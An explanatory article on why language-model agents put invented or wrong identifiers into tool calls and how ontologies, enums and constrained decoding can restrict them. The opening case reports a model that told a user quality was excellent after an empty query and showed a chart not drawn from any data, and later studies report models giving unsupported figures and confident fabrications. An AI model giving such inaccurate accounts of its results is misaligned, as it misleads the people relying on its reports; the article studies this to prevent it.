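# Grounding language-model agents in domain ontologies to prevent invalid identifiers and invented entities

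## What is an invalid identifier, and what does an ontology have to do with it?

An invalid identifier is a code that looks valid but refers to nothing, such as a customer number that no customer has or the name of a table that is not in the database. Language models sometimes write such codes when they operate business software, which expects exact strings where people would use ordinary words. In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable description of the things in a domain and how they relate. Software can consult one to supply the right code or reject a wrong one before it does harm.

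*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) reports a case from a simulated aerospace plant. Chethan, who works at Siemens, had connected Qwen3-32B, an open language model from 2025, to twelve analytics tools, and a user asked for non-conformance trends at the bonding station. The reply read well, citing adhesive curing temperatures above the limit and NADCAP, the aerospace industry's accreditation scheme for special processes. But the database query behind it contained the condition `WHERE station_id = 'BOND-1'`, and the plant had no station BOND-1. Its bonding station, the fourth on a line of six, had the code S4. The query matched zero rows, and the model treated the empty result as a sign that nobody had recorded any failures and told the user that quality at the station was excellent. In fact, the station had the line's highest rate of non-conformance reports that week. Chethan also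 reports that the model presented a chart of failure modes, which did not come from the plant's data, since the query had returned nothing.

This is one anecdote from a simulated plant. Chethan then measured how often the error occurred and found an invented code in 43% of calls with a free-text parameter.

### Why the error is hard to see

A doubtful reader can look up a false statement in an answer, but BOND-1 appeared in a query that most readers never open. The query was well-formed, and the database correctly returned no rows for a station called BOND-1. The empty result looked ordinary because real stations also have weeks without failures.

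Commercial software behaves in much the same way. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to live APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. In one of these, a people-search service, a search for staff with the seniority `vp` at companies of a given size returned 28,417 people. The same search with `vice_president` returned zero, because the vendor's vocabulary does not include that term. Both responses carried the status code 200, which means success, and neither contained an error message, so nothing in the second response showed whether no such people existed or the service did not recognise the term.

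Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary tasks on services whose documentation did not list all the accepted terms. In 41% of the runs that ended on an empty result, the model told the user that the thing did not exist, and in 28% it said so without a hedge. In another 12%, the model supplied a figure that had not come from the service. Most replies contained some hedge, so the confident all-clear in Chethan's plant is a common outcome but not the usual one. Even a hedged reply leaves the user with the wrong impression and less information than the model had.

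Models notice a fault much more often when the tool returns an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools that six models were using, none of them from the newest generation, and recorded whether each model treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values. Kraishan's faults were in the tool's response, whereas BOND-1 came from the model itself. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), which comes closer to that situation, found that models often recover from choosing the wrong tool, but tend to trust whatever the tool returns after they enter a wrong parameter value. In most of its parameter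 cases, success fell by more than 12%, compared with less than 8% for a wrong choice of tool.

### Agents, tool calls and identifiers

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools and reading their results. The tools let it do things that text alone cannot, such as making API calls, writing code and querying databases (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing with Insights*).

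A tool call is a structured request containing a tool's name and values for its parameters. The developer first gives the model a description of each tool, usually in JSON Schema notation, with the name and type of every parameter. To check the bonding station's performance, the model writes a call to `get_station_performance` with a value for `station_id`. An ordinary program runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before writing its next step.

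The schema often does little to constrain this process. If it declares `station_id` only as a string, it accepts S4, BOND-1 and any other string. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions and found that only 15.2% declared any constraint a machine could check, such as a list of values, a pattern or a numeric range. For the rest, a program can verify little beyond the type.

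The value in question is very often an identifier, which *Identifiers for the 21st century* (McMurry, Juty and colleagues, 2017) defines as a sequence of characters that identifies an entity. Some identifiers are descriptive, so a person can read part of their meaning from the string. Others are opaque, so nobody can work them out from the name of the thing they stand for. *Use of globally unique identifiers (GUIDs) to link herbarium specimen records*, a paper on collections of dried plants, gives an example of each. The code `Uconn:CONN:CONN00050395` shows which institution owns a specimen, while a random string such as `e3ad9bb3-cb8e-475c-aff5-87f877b56120` gives no such information. S4 counts as opaque here because, although it may hint at the fourth station, no one could derive it from the word "bonding". A descriptive code for that station might have been BOND-1.

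Database designers have good reasons to prefer opaque codes to descriptive ones. One is that names change. In Wikidata, an open database that accompanies Wikipedia, Eswatini kept the code Q1050 when it changed its name from Swaziland (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020, *Knowledge Graphs*). Descriptive codes can also be ambiguous. A record labelled "Santiago" might concern the capital of Chile, a city in Cuba, another in Spain, or an indie rock band. McMurry and colleagues therefore advise database builders to keep meaning out of identifiers and store it in the accompanying record. This advice is sound for databases but awkward for agents, which cannot infer a code that has no meaning.

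An agent with a lookup tool can check the code first, but it does not always do so. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should decline to act, examined 25 cases in detail. Among them, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 acted without first resolving an identifier. In another case, Kimi and Claude Sonnet treated a single "not found" result as final.

### Ontologies, taxonomies and knowledge graphs

The usual definition of an ontology as a specification of a conceptualization comes from *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993). A conceptualization is, roughly, the set of objects, concepts and relations that someone assumes to exist in an area of interest. This definition is not very helpful. *What is an Ontology?* (Neuhaus, 2018) calls it an "intellectual placebo" because "conceptualization" is less clear than "ontology" itself.

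Hogan and colleagues define an ontology as a concrete, formal representation of what terms mean within the scope of their use. Their example is the word "event". One ontology may state that an event has exactly one venue and one starting time, which excludes the Olympics, while another may allow several of each and count the Olympics as an event. Neither is more correct than the other, because an ontology records a convention and is useful to the extent that people agree on it and keep to it.

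A taxonomy is narrower than an ontology and sorts items into a hierarchy of kinds. Chethan illustrates the difference with a temperature sensor on a soldering line, which is called TT-4201 by process engineers, %IW64 in the machine's controller, and ReflowZone4 in the production software. A taxonomy would file the three names in three hierarchies, while an ontology can also record that they refer to one device, what limits apply to it, and what depends on it. In practice, most ontologies contain a taxonomy. One example is SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with more than 350,000 concepts, according to *Ontologies, Context Graphs, and Semantic Layers* (Talisman, 2026). Its taxonomy classes a heart attack as a type of ischemic heart disease, and SNOMED CT also records that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing.

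Hogan and colleagues define a knowledge graph as one whose nodes represent entities of interest and whose edges represent relations between them. Each labelled edge records a fact, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile". An ontology usually supplies the schema, which defines the kinds of entity and relation that the graph may contain. In an example from *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024), the ontology defines the classes "Company" and "Country", and Samsung and Korea are individual members of those classes.

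This division between the schema and the individuals matters for catching invalid identifiers. An ontology may state that every station belongs to a work centre and has a set of possible failure codes, but only a list of the actual stations can show that BOND-1 does not exist. Some authors count such a list as part of the ontology and others place it in the knowledge graph or an ordinary database, so two products that both advertise "ontology grounding" may differ in whether they include the list that would have caught the error. In some fields, the identifiers belong to the classes themselves. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, gives each of its terms an identifier such as GO:0001822, so its list of classes is the list to check against.

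The word also covers very different degrees of formality, although later variants of Gruber's definition add words such as "formal" and "shared". OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is at the formal end. An author writes logical axioms in it, and a program called a reasoner draws conclusions from them. If the axioms state that station S4 requires a certain certificate and that a given operator lacks it, a suitable OWL model would let the reasoner conclude that the operator may not work there. Chethan's own ontology is at the loose end. It is a Python file of 700 to 770 lines for each industry, with 45 named constants and no program logic. One constant lists the stations, each with its name, work centre and typical cycle times. In the aerospace version, S3 is riveting, S4 is bonding, and S6 is final assembly.

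Chethan defends the choice on practical grounds. When a tool call arrives, the software has to check whether its value is in the current list, which is a test of set membership and requires no logical inference. If the valid set (all the values that the parameter may take at that moment) is *V* = {S1, S2, S3, S4, S5, S6}, the software checks only whether *v* ∈ *V* for the value *v* in the call. S4 passes and BOND-1 fails, and a validator in Chethan's finished system rejects BOND-1 before the query runs. Many of the protections that developers build around agents need nothing more elaborate. The drawback of a plain file is that it provides no way to detect contradictions in its contents, which a reasoner could find.

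Grounding here means tying a model's output to entities that exist according to an external source. A list of codes rules out BOND-1, but an agent that sees only the six codes can't tell which one is the bonding station. It also needs the label "Bonding" next to S4. Hogan and colleagues use "grounding" in a related sense, for the labels, aliases, coordinates and links that make clear which real thing a node refers to.

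### Three ways for an identifier to be wrong

An agent can put a well-formed but wrong identifier into a tool call in three ways.

- The identifier does not exist. BOND-1 is the example: no station in the plant has that code, so the query finds nothing.
- The identifier exists and names something else. Had the agent asked for S3, it would have received genuine figures about riveting and could have presented them as figures about bonding. This is a wrong-entity error.
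- The identifier was right in another version or at another site. S4 is the bonding station in Chethan's aerospace plant, and in the pharmaceutical plant it is the station that compresses tablets. Time can have the same effect as distance: McMurry and colleagues note that the protein database UniProt split its entry P29358 into two new ones, P68250 and P68251, so anyone who relies on an old list has a code that no longer stands for a current entry.

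A membership check catches only some of these. It rejects every code that is missing from the current list, but it accepts S3, because S3 is a real station. A code from another version or site may pass or fail. A retired code fails if someone has removed it from the list, while S4, carried over from the aerospace plant to the pharmaceutical one, passes and returns data on tablets. Such collisions are more likely when codes are short and simple. McMurry and colleagues give the example of 9606, which by itself could refer to a PubMed article, a PubChem chemical, a gene or any of several biological taxa, depending on the database.

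All of these differ from a malformed call, which breaks the tool's schema by, for example, leaving out a required parameter, misspelling a parameter's name, or sending text where the tool expects a number. Classifications of agents' mistakes usually separate such faults from wrong values. ToolScan, a scheme summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), has separate entries for incorrect argument names, types and values. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) separates missing information and mismatches with the tool's specification from "task deviation", where a value departs from what the task requires. BOND-1 satisfies a schema that asks for a string, so it counts as a wrong value. The same category also includes S3, although checking a list of stations would reveal only one of the two errors.

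Malformed calls are the easier problem, because software can usually detect them without knowing anything about the plant or the company, and agents tend to notice the resulting error message. In Kraishan's trials, the models treated a rejected parameter name as a problem 91.2% of the time. But when Li and colleagues wrote a company-size range as "51-200" instead of the "51,200" that the people-search service expected, the service discarded the filter without reporting an error and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

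## Why do language models produce identifiers that do not exist?

A language model writes an identifier as it writes all text, one token (a short chunk of text) at a time. The result can look plausible without existing, as *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) points out. Older programs for medical coding choose from a fixed list of codes, so they cannot return a code outside it, but a language model has no such list unless someone supplies one.

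A model can infer very little about an opaque code from the term it stands for. The Gene Ontology's code for kidney development is GO:0001822, and its code for kidney morphogenesis is GO:0060993. Unless the code is in its context, a model can write it correctly only if it memorised which code belongs to which term during training. The format is much easier to learn, because every Gene Ontology code is the prefix "GO:" followed by seven digits. A model trained on enough of these codes can write one that looks right even if it has not memorised the one it needs.

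Language models have probably had no chance to memorise a company's private codes. Gene Ontology codes appear in thousands of scientific papers, but a particular factory's station list rarely appears anywhere public. Chethan's plant was a simulation, so Qwen3-32B's training data almost certainly didn't include the fact that the plant's bonding station is S4. The data did include many codes made of a shortened word, a hyphen and a number, a pattern that BOND-1 fits well. The 43% rate of invented codes that Chethan measured is therefore not very surprising.

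### Facts without a pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical account of the same problem. They compare two tasks, writing a valid answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by accepting every answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. Spelling is easy to judge because it follows patterns, but birthdays are hard because nothing in a person's name shows which day is correct.

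They call such cases arbitrary facts and model them as if someone had drawn each correct answer at random. Opaque identifiers fit this description closely, although the paper's own example is birthdays. For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on the singleton rate, *sr*, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. After training on *N* examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

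*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it favours and how often those answers occur. Ordinary pretraining tends to make *δ* small. The other two corrections are usually small as well. For birthdays, 2/364 is about half a percentage point, and the term with *N* shrinks as the training data grows. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

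The bound depends on facts the model has seen once because they give an estimate of how many it has never seen. If many facts in a sample occur only once, the sample probably missed many more, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala (2023) made an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once. Models should therefore do well on famous codes and badly on obscure ones.

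The theorem assumes that users' questions resemble the training text, so it does not give an error rate for a company's private codes. It also applies only to base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. A model could avoid every invention by answering "I don't know" when it has not memorised the fact.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom admit ignorance because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each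 wrong answer. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing at a code the model only partly recalls would score worse on average than abstaining.

This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem, because it shows that the tests reward guessing but not how much less models would guess under different scoring. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) does show that models guess confidently. It asked 17 models for programming entities that were impossible or did not exist, and 66% of the resulting hallucinations were confident fabrications. Tool calls probably increase guessing, because a required parameter such as `station_id` has no agreed value for "unknown". An agent that doesn't know the code has to abandon the call and either ask the user or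 look the code up.

### What models remember of public codes

Public ontologies allow a direct test of the memorisation account. In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave four models concept names and asked for their codes. The models, now old, were Pythia-12B, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The concepts came from the Gene Ontology, the anatomy ontology Uberon, the disease classification ICD-10, and Wikidata. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the code exactly.

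GPT-4 did best on all four but still got most of the codes wrong. Bombieri and colleagues report that on the Gene Ontology, 12.7% of its codes were right and 87.3% were wrong, and that 7.63% of the wrong ones did not exist. Invented codes therefore made up about 6.7% of all its answers (0.873 × 0.0763), and the remaining 80.6% were real codes that belonged to other concepts.

| GPT-4's answers | Concepts tested | Right code | Nonexistent code | Real code for another concept |
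|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 12.7% | 6.7% | 80.6% |
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 37.5% | 18.9% | 43.6% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 83.0% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0.7% | 15.0% | 84.3% |

The values in the last column are much higher than random guessing would produce. There are ten million possible seven-digit numbers and only 42,854 Gene Ontology concepts in the test, so a random number would match a real code about once in 233 tries. Guessing within the ranges where real codes cluster would do better, but hardly well enough to make 92% of the wrong answers real codes. GPT-4 had evidently memorised many codes but not reliably which concept each belonged to. It also repeated codes, giving only 12,308 different ones for the 42,854 concepts. Its wrong codes often belonged to concepts with similar names. For example, it might give the code for "heart trabecula morphogenesis"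 when asked for "heart valve morphogenesis".

A list of valid codes would have rejected only about one in thirteen of GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology codes, because the rest were real codes for other terms. The proportion should be higher for private codes, such as those of an industrial plant, because a model that has never seen them can't mistake one for another.

Bombieri and colleagues then used Google searches to count how many web documents contained both a concept's name and its code. They sorted the concepts into 50 groups by this count and compared the counts with each group's average accuracy. For GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98 on the Gene Ontology and 0.92 on ICD-10, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rose with frequency. Correlations between group averages are usually stronger than correlations between individual concepts, and Google counts are only a proxy for frequency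 in the training data, which the developers have not published. Even so, the result is what we would expect if the models memorise identifiers.

Born and colleagues, using newer models, found almost no relation between how common a medical concept is and how often the models invented a code for it (a correlation of −0.04). This is compatible with Bombieri and colleagues' result because the two studies measured frequency differently. Born and colleagues counted concepts in hospital discharge summaries, whereas Bombieri and colleagues counted documents that contained both the name and the code. Doctors often write about tremor without adding HP:0001337, its code in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease. A model's training text can therefore mention tremor many times without ever including the code.

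Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, show that a model can be much better at naming a concept than at giving its code. They gave three models 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases and asked for the most obvious phenotype terms and their codes. GPT-4o produced 117 terms. The code was wrong for 67 of them, and 40 were "fabricated", meaning the researchers could not find them on the ontology's website.

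The counts of incorrect codes and fabricated terms overlap, so adding them would count some terms twice. The smaller of the two Llama models produced 63 terms, of which 62 had incorrect codes and 26 were fabricated, so at least 25 terms were in both groups. Probably all the fabricated terms also count as having incorrect codes, since a term that is not in the ontology has no correct code. The suggestions were still useful. Junior doctors who saw GPT-4o's terms and then searched the ontology described 67.4% of the images correctly, compared with 20.4% for doctors who only searched.

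Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to invent phenotype codes, but report that this did not become a real concern. Accuracy was still poor. GPT-4's best F1 score on scientific abstracts was 0.37 without a list of names and codes in the prompt, and 0.58 with one. F1 combines how many of the model's codes were right with how many of the correct codes it found. The list was unusually helpful because it contained only the concepts that appeared in the test texts.

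### Newer models and check digits

Newer models still produce codes that do not exist. Born and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the SNOMED CT codes of phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of their codes did not exist in the current US release. When each distinct code is counted once, the share rises to between 19% and 55%, because the models repeated the correct codes for common conditions many times, while most of the nonexistent codes appeared only once or a few times.

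In one version of the test, the researchers marked the phrases in advance, so the models only had to supply codes. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected code for 45.3% of the phrases, a nonexistent code for 13.6%, and a real but different code for 41.1%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 29.8%, 14.3% and 55.9%. The count of nonexistent codes does not depend on the answer key, but the split between expected and different codes does. That split calls for caution because the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival product, and they used that product to produce much of the key.

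GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented codes slightly more often for the marked phrases than for phrases they chose themselves, perhaps because they could no longer skip the difficult ones. Claude Opus 4.6's rate for the marked phrases was 13.6%. When it chose the phrases itself, its rate was the same if it had to give their exact positions in the text, but 10.9% if it quoted them. The worst cases were short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV and MCH. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered these with codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. For MCV, a measure of the size of red blood cells, it once gave 787-2, which is a correct LOINC code, and another time 33728-7, which stands for the largest dimension of a tumour.

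SNOMED CT codes also show which parts of a format the models have learned. Each code ends in a check digit, which a formula derives from the digits before it. Between 96% and 99% of the distinct invented codes broke SNOMED CT's formatting rules, nearly always because this digit was wrong. (The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about one third, which does not match its own tables.) The models had learned what the codes look like but did not calculate the check digit. Random final digits would be wrong 90% of the time, so the higher failure rate may mean that many of the invented codes are real codes with one digit changed or two swapped, which are the errors check digits are designed to catch.

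SNOMED CT codes include a check digit, so software can reject most invented codes without a list of the real ones. Few business systems offer this protection. A code such as S4 has no check digit, and neither does a Gene Ontology code.

The ratio of invented codes to misused real ones varies with the task. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* reports 18.8 nonexistent codes and 15.6 misused real ones per 100 operations, a much more even split than GPT-4's on the Gene Ontology.

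### Can further training fill the gap?

If a model produces invalid codes because it never memorised the real ones, an obvious response is to train it on them. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, tried this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a narrower set of examples. For each of three vocabularies, they took 200 name-code pairs, phrased each pair as a question in five ways, and trained the model on the resulting 1,000 examples in 20 passes.

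After fine-tuning, the model gave the right code for 79.5% of the 200 Gene Ontology terms it had trained on, up from 2.5%. Among about 1,640 terms that were not in the training set, it gained the correct code for 0.7% and lost it for 1.8%, so it ended up slightly worse than before. For the Human Phenotype Ontology, the gain was only 2.5% even on codes the model had trained on. Pericharla and colleagues attribute this to how rarely those codes appear in print. In their sample, the phenotype terms appeared in the biomedical literature more than 20,000 times each on average, and the codes about once.

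The model improved modestly on gene symbol and protein pairs it had not trained on, which it did not do for either set of opaque codes. The symbol for tumor protein p53, for example, is TP53, which a reader can partly work out from the name. From protein to symbol, the model gained correct answers on 7.0% of the pairs and lost them on 4.6%. From symbol to protein, it gained 13.9% and lost 6.0%.

Gene symbols are also far more common in print than Gene Ontology codes, so this comparison alone cannot show that readability made the difference. The journal version of *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) added a better comparison, between gene symbols and gene numbers. Every human gene with an approved symbol also has an opaque number; TP53, for example, is also HGNC:11998. The gains from fine-tuning on symbols carried over to genes outside the training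 set, while fine-tuning on the numbers brought little improvement of any kind. This comparison holds the subject matter constant, although the symbols are still more familiar than the numbers.

A company could use the same method to train a model on its own station codes or customer numbers. The training data would have to include every code, because learning some does not help with the rest, and the company would have to retrain the model whenever the list changed. Memorisation is also uneven. *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning* tracked individual pairs of terms and codes through training and sorted them into those the model learned quickly, learned late, never learned, or learned and then lost. Pericharla and colleagues do not recommend fine-tuning for production use, where they consider looking up the code more reliable.

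### Invented package names

Models also invent descriptive names. Programmers install shared code by naming a package in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the open models have improved much more than the commercial ones.

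All five models invented the same 104 names. Random errors are unlikely to coincide so often, so the models more likely apply the same naming patterns. If many real packages follow a pattern, several models will independently produce the same nonexistent name that fits it. BOND-1 looks like the same kind of error. It is a descriptive name formed by a sensible rule, but the plant's identifiers did not follow that rule.

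The shared names also create a security risk, because an attacker can register a package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. So far this seems uncommon. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, and that one of those packages contained malware.

### Copying and reasoning

An agent may also miscopy a correct identifier from the user's request or an earlier tool result. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, separates this error from invention by counting a parameter value as hallucinated only if it came from neither the user nor the earlier steps. Miscopying is probably a minor cause of invalid identifiers. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on very repetitive ones. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 variously wrote too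 many, too few, or none. Long business identifiers usually look much more like random strings than like repetitive ones.

It is less clear whether stronger reasoning helps. Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps when the answer can be worked out. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning model reliably counted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling out the word, while the company's ordinary model failed. But a model cannot work out the code S4 from the word "bonding". Reasoning could still help indirectly if it led the agent to notice that it did not have the code and to look it up.

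Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes models invent or misuse tools more often. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that required a tool they did not have, and recorded how often the models invented one or misused an irrelevant one. With no tools available, Qwen3-32B, the model in Chethan's plant, did so in 5.1% of cases with reasoning off and 8.8% with it on. When the only available tool was irrelevant, turning reasoning on raised the rate from 46.6% to 50.7%. Training had a much larger effect on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With no tools available, its rate was 34.8% before training, 41.4% after training to call tools directly, and 90.2% after the same training with a compulsory reasoning step.

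These were small and medium-sized models, and they invented tools, not values for a real tool's parameters. *System 1 agents* (2026) is more relevant to invented identifiers because it reports invented values, which appeared in about 5.6% of tool calls by Gemma 4 E4B and 8.7% by Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B. Both are small models and were run with reasoning on. Without figures for the same models with reasoning off, we cannot tell whether reasoning made invented values more or less common.

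## How can a model be limited to identifiers that exist?

A model cannot recall a code it never memorised, so the software around it has to supply the valid codes. It can do this in four ways before or during generation: list the codes in the tool's description, block every token that would lead to an unlisted code, search for the code after the model has named the entity in words, or show the model short names and translate them into codes. Developers can combine these methods and add a check on the finished call.

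### Listing the codes

The simplest method is an enum, a parameter type that lists every permitted value. With free text, the station parameter in Chethan's aerospace plant would look like this:

```json
"station_id": {
  "type": "string"
}
```

With an enum and labels from the ontology, it becomes:

```json
"station_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "enum": ["S1", "S2", "S3", "S4", "S5", "S6"],
  "description": "S1 CNC milling, S2 drilling, S3 riveting,
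                  S4 bonding, S5 non-destructive testing,
                  S6 final assembly"
}
```

Chethan's software takes the six codes from the ontology file it has loaded. The food and beverage plant has 14 stations, so its file produces a longer list without any change to the tool's code. The labels go in the description because an enum can hold only values.

On its own, an enum is only text that the model reads before it writes the call. The model will usually pick a listed value, but it can still write an unlisted one such as BOND-1. Some providers offer a strict mode that restricts the model to the listed values. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a number of passengers. Claude might send the word "two" without strict mode, but always sends the number 2 with it.

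### Blocking every other token

Strict mode relies on constrained decoding. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. It sets those of the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

*q*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) · *m*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*) · *m*(*u*)

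Here *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* given the text so far, and *q*(*t*) is the probability after masking. The mask *m*(*t*) is 1 if the code so far, with *t* added, is the beginning of at least one valid code, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all tokens *u*.

The software can find the permitted tokens quickly by storing the valid codes in a prefix tree, in which codes that begin the same way share a branch. For example, if a plant has only three stations, S3 for riveting, S4 for bonding, and BOLT-1 for bolting, then S3 and S4 share a branch because both begin with S.

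```
start
├── S
│   ├── 3       S3
│   └── 4       S4
└── BO
    └── LT-1    BOLT-1
```

Suppose a user asks about the bonding station and the model has not seen any labels. For the first token, it gives "BO" a probability of 80% and "S" 20%. After "S", it gives 70% to "4", 10% to "3" and 20% to other digits. The mask removes the other digits and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8, so "4" rises to 87.5% and "3" to 12.5%, as intended.

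The problem is in the other branch. The mask permits "BO" because BOLT-1 begins with it, so "BO" keeps its 80%. But almost all of that 80% was for BOND-1, since after "BO" the model gives 99% to "ND-1" and 1% to "LT-1". The mask then removes "ND-1", which raises "LT-1" from 1% to 100%.

| Code | Model's own probability | Share among valid codes | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 2.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
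| S4 | 14.0% | 83.3% | 17.5% |
| BOLT-1 | 0.8% | 4.8% | 80.0% |
| BOND-1 | 79.2% | – | 0% |
| Other codes in S | 4.0% | – | 0% |

Before masking, the model gave S4 more than 17 times the probability of BOLT-1. After masking, BOLT-1 is more than four times as likely as S4. The mask checks only the next token, so it allows "BO" even though almost all of the probability on "BO" belongs to a code that does not exist. The resulting error is also harder to catch than the original one, because a validator would have rejected BOND-1 but accepts BOLT-1.

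These numbers are made up to show the effect, which should be much smaller when the model has seen the labels. It would then put most of its probability on "S" from the start, leaving the mask little to remove, so labels and masks work best together.

Another remedy is beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at once and compares the probabilities of whole sequences. If the software sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero but doesn't scale up the others, S4 scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and BOLT-1 scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so the search ranks S4 higher. This works only if the search keeps the "S" branch long enough to compare it.

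### Masking paths through a knowledge graph

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) applies this kind of beam search to whole chains of facts to answer questions from Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. For the question "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", a useful path runs from Ferguson to his child Thomas, then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali.

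The system collects every path of up to two links from the entities in the question, converts each path to text, and stores the results in a prefix tree. A version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for this task, then generates ten paths, with the mask restricting it to paths in the tree. After each path, the system removes the mask and the model proposes an answer. A general model, such as ChatGPT, reads all ten paths and proposed answers and gives the final answer.

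With the mask, every path behind a correct answer existed in the graph. Without it, only 48.1% of such paths existed on Complex WebQuestions, a set of multi-step questions, although the system answered almost as many questions correctly. For example, the unmasked model wrote that the American footballer JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa and then correctly answered that he came from Mobile, Alabama.

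Restricting a model to real paths can do more harm than good if the model has not learned which ones to choose. On WebQSP, a set of simpler questions, the system used the same mask with a Llama model before and after fine-tuning. It found a correct answer for 28% of questions before fine-tuning and 93% after. The untuned model scored 55.5% when it answered from memory without any graph.

The method also keeps the graph out of the prompt. Luo and colleagues report an average of 231 input tokens and 3.6 seconds per question, compared with 7,069 tokens and 16.1 seconds for an agent that explores the graph through repeated model calls. They could swap in another knowledge graph's prefix tree without retraining the model. With ChatGPT as the general model, accuracy rose from 85% to 92% on another set of Freebase questions, but only from 64% to 66% on medical questions with a medical graph.

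A company that runs an open model can build such a tree itself. With a hosted model, it has to use the provider's strict mode, which limits the size of the schema.

### How long can the list be?

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* gives the clearest limits. As of August 2026, a schema could contain up to 1,000 enum values in total. If a single enum had more than 250 values, those values could total at most 15,000 characters. All the names and values in the schema could total at most 120,000 characters. A list of 1,000 codes fits if the codes average 15 characters or fewer, but a list of UUIDs, the random 36-character strings that many databases use as keys, can hold at most 416. The limit on the number of values used to be lower. In a forum post, *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, a developer reported that OpenAI's service had rejected a schema with 520 values because it allowed only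 500.

These limits are high enough for the stations in a plant, but far too low for the Gene Ontology or SNOMED CT. They can also be too low for a company's customer list, since many companies have more than 1,000 customers.

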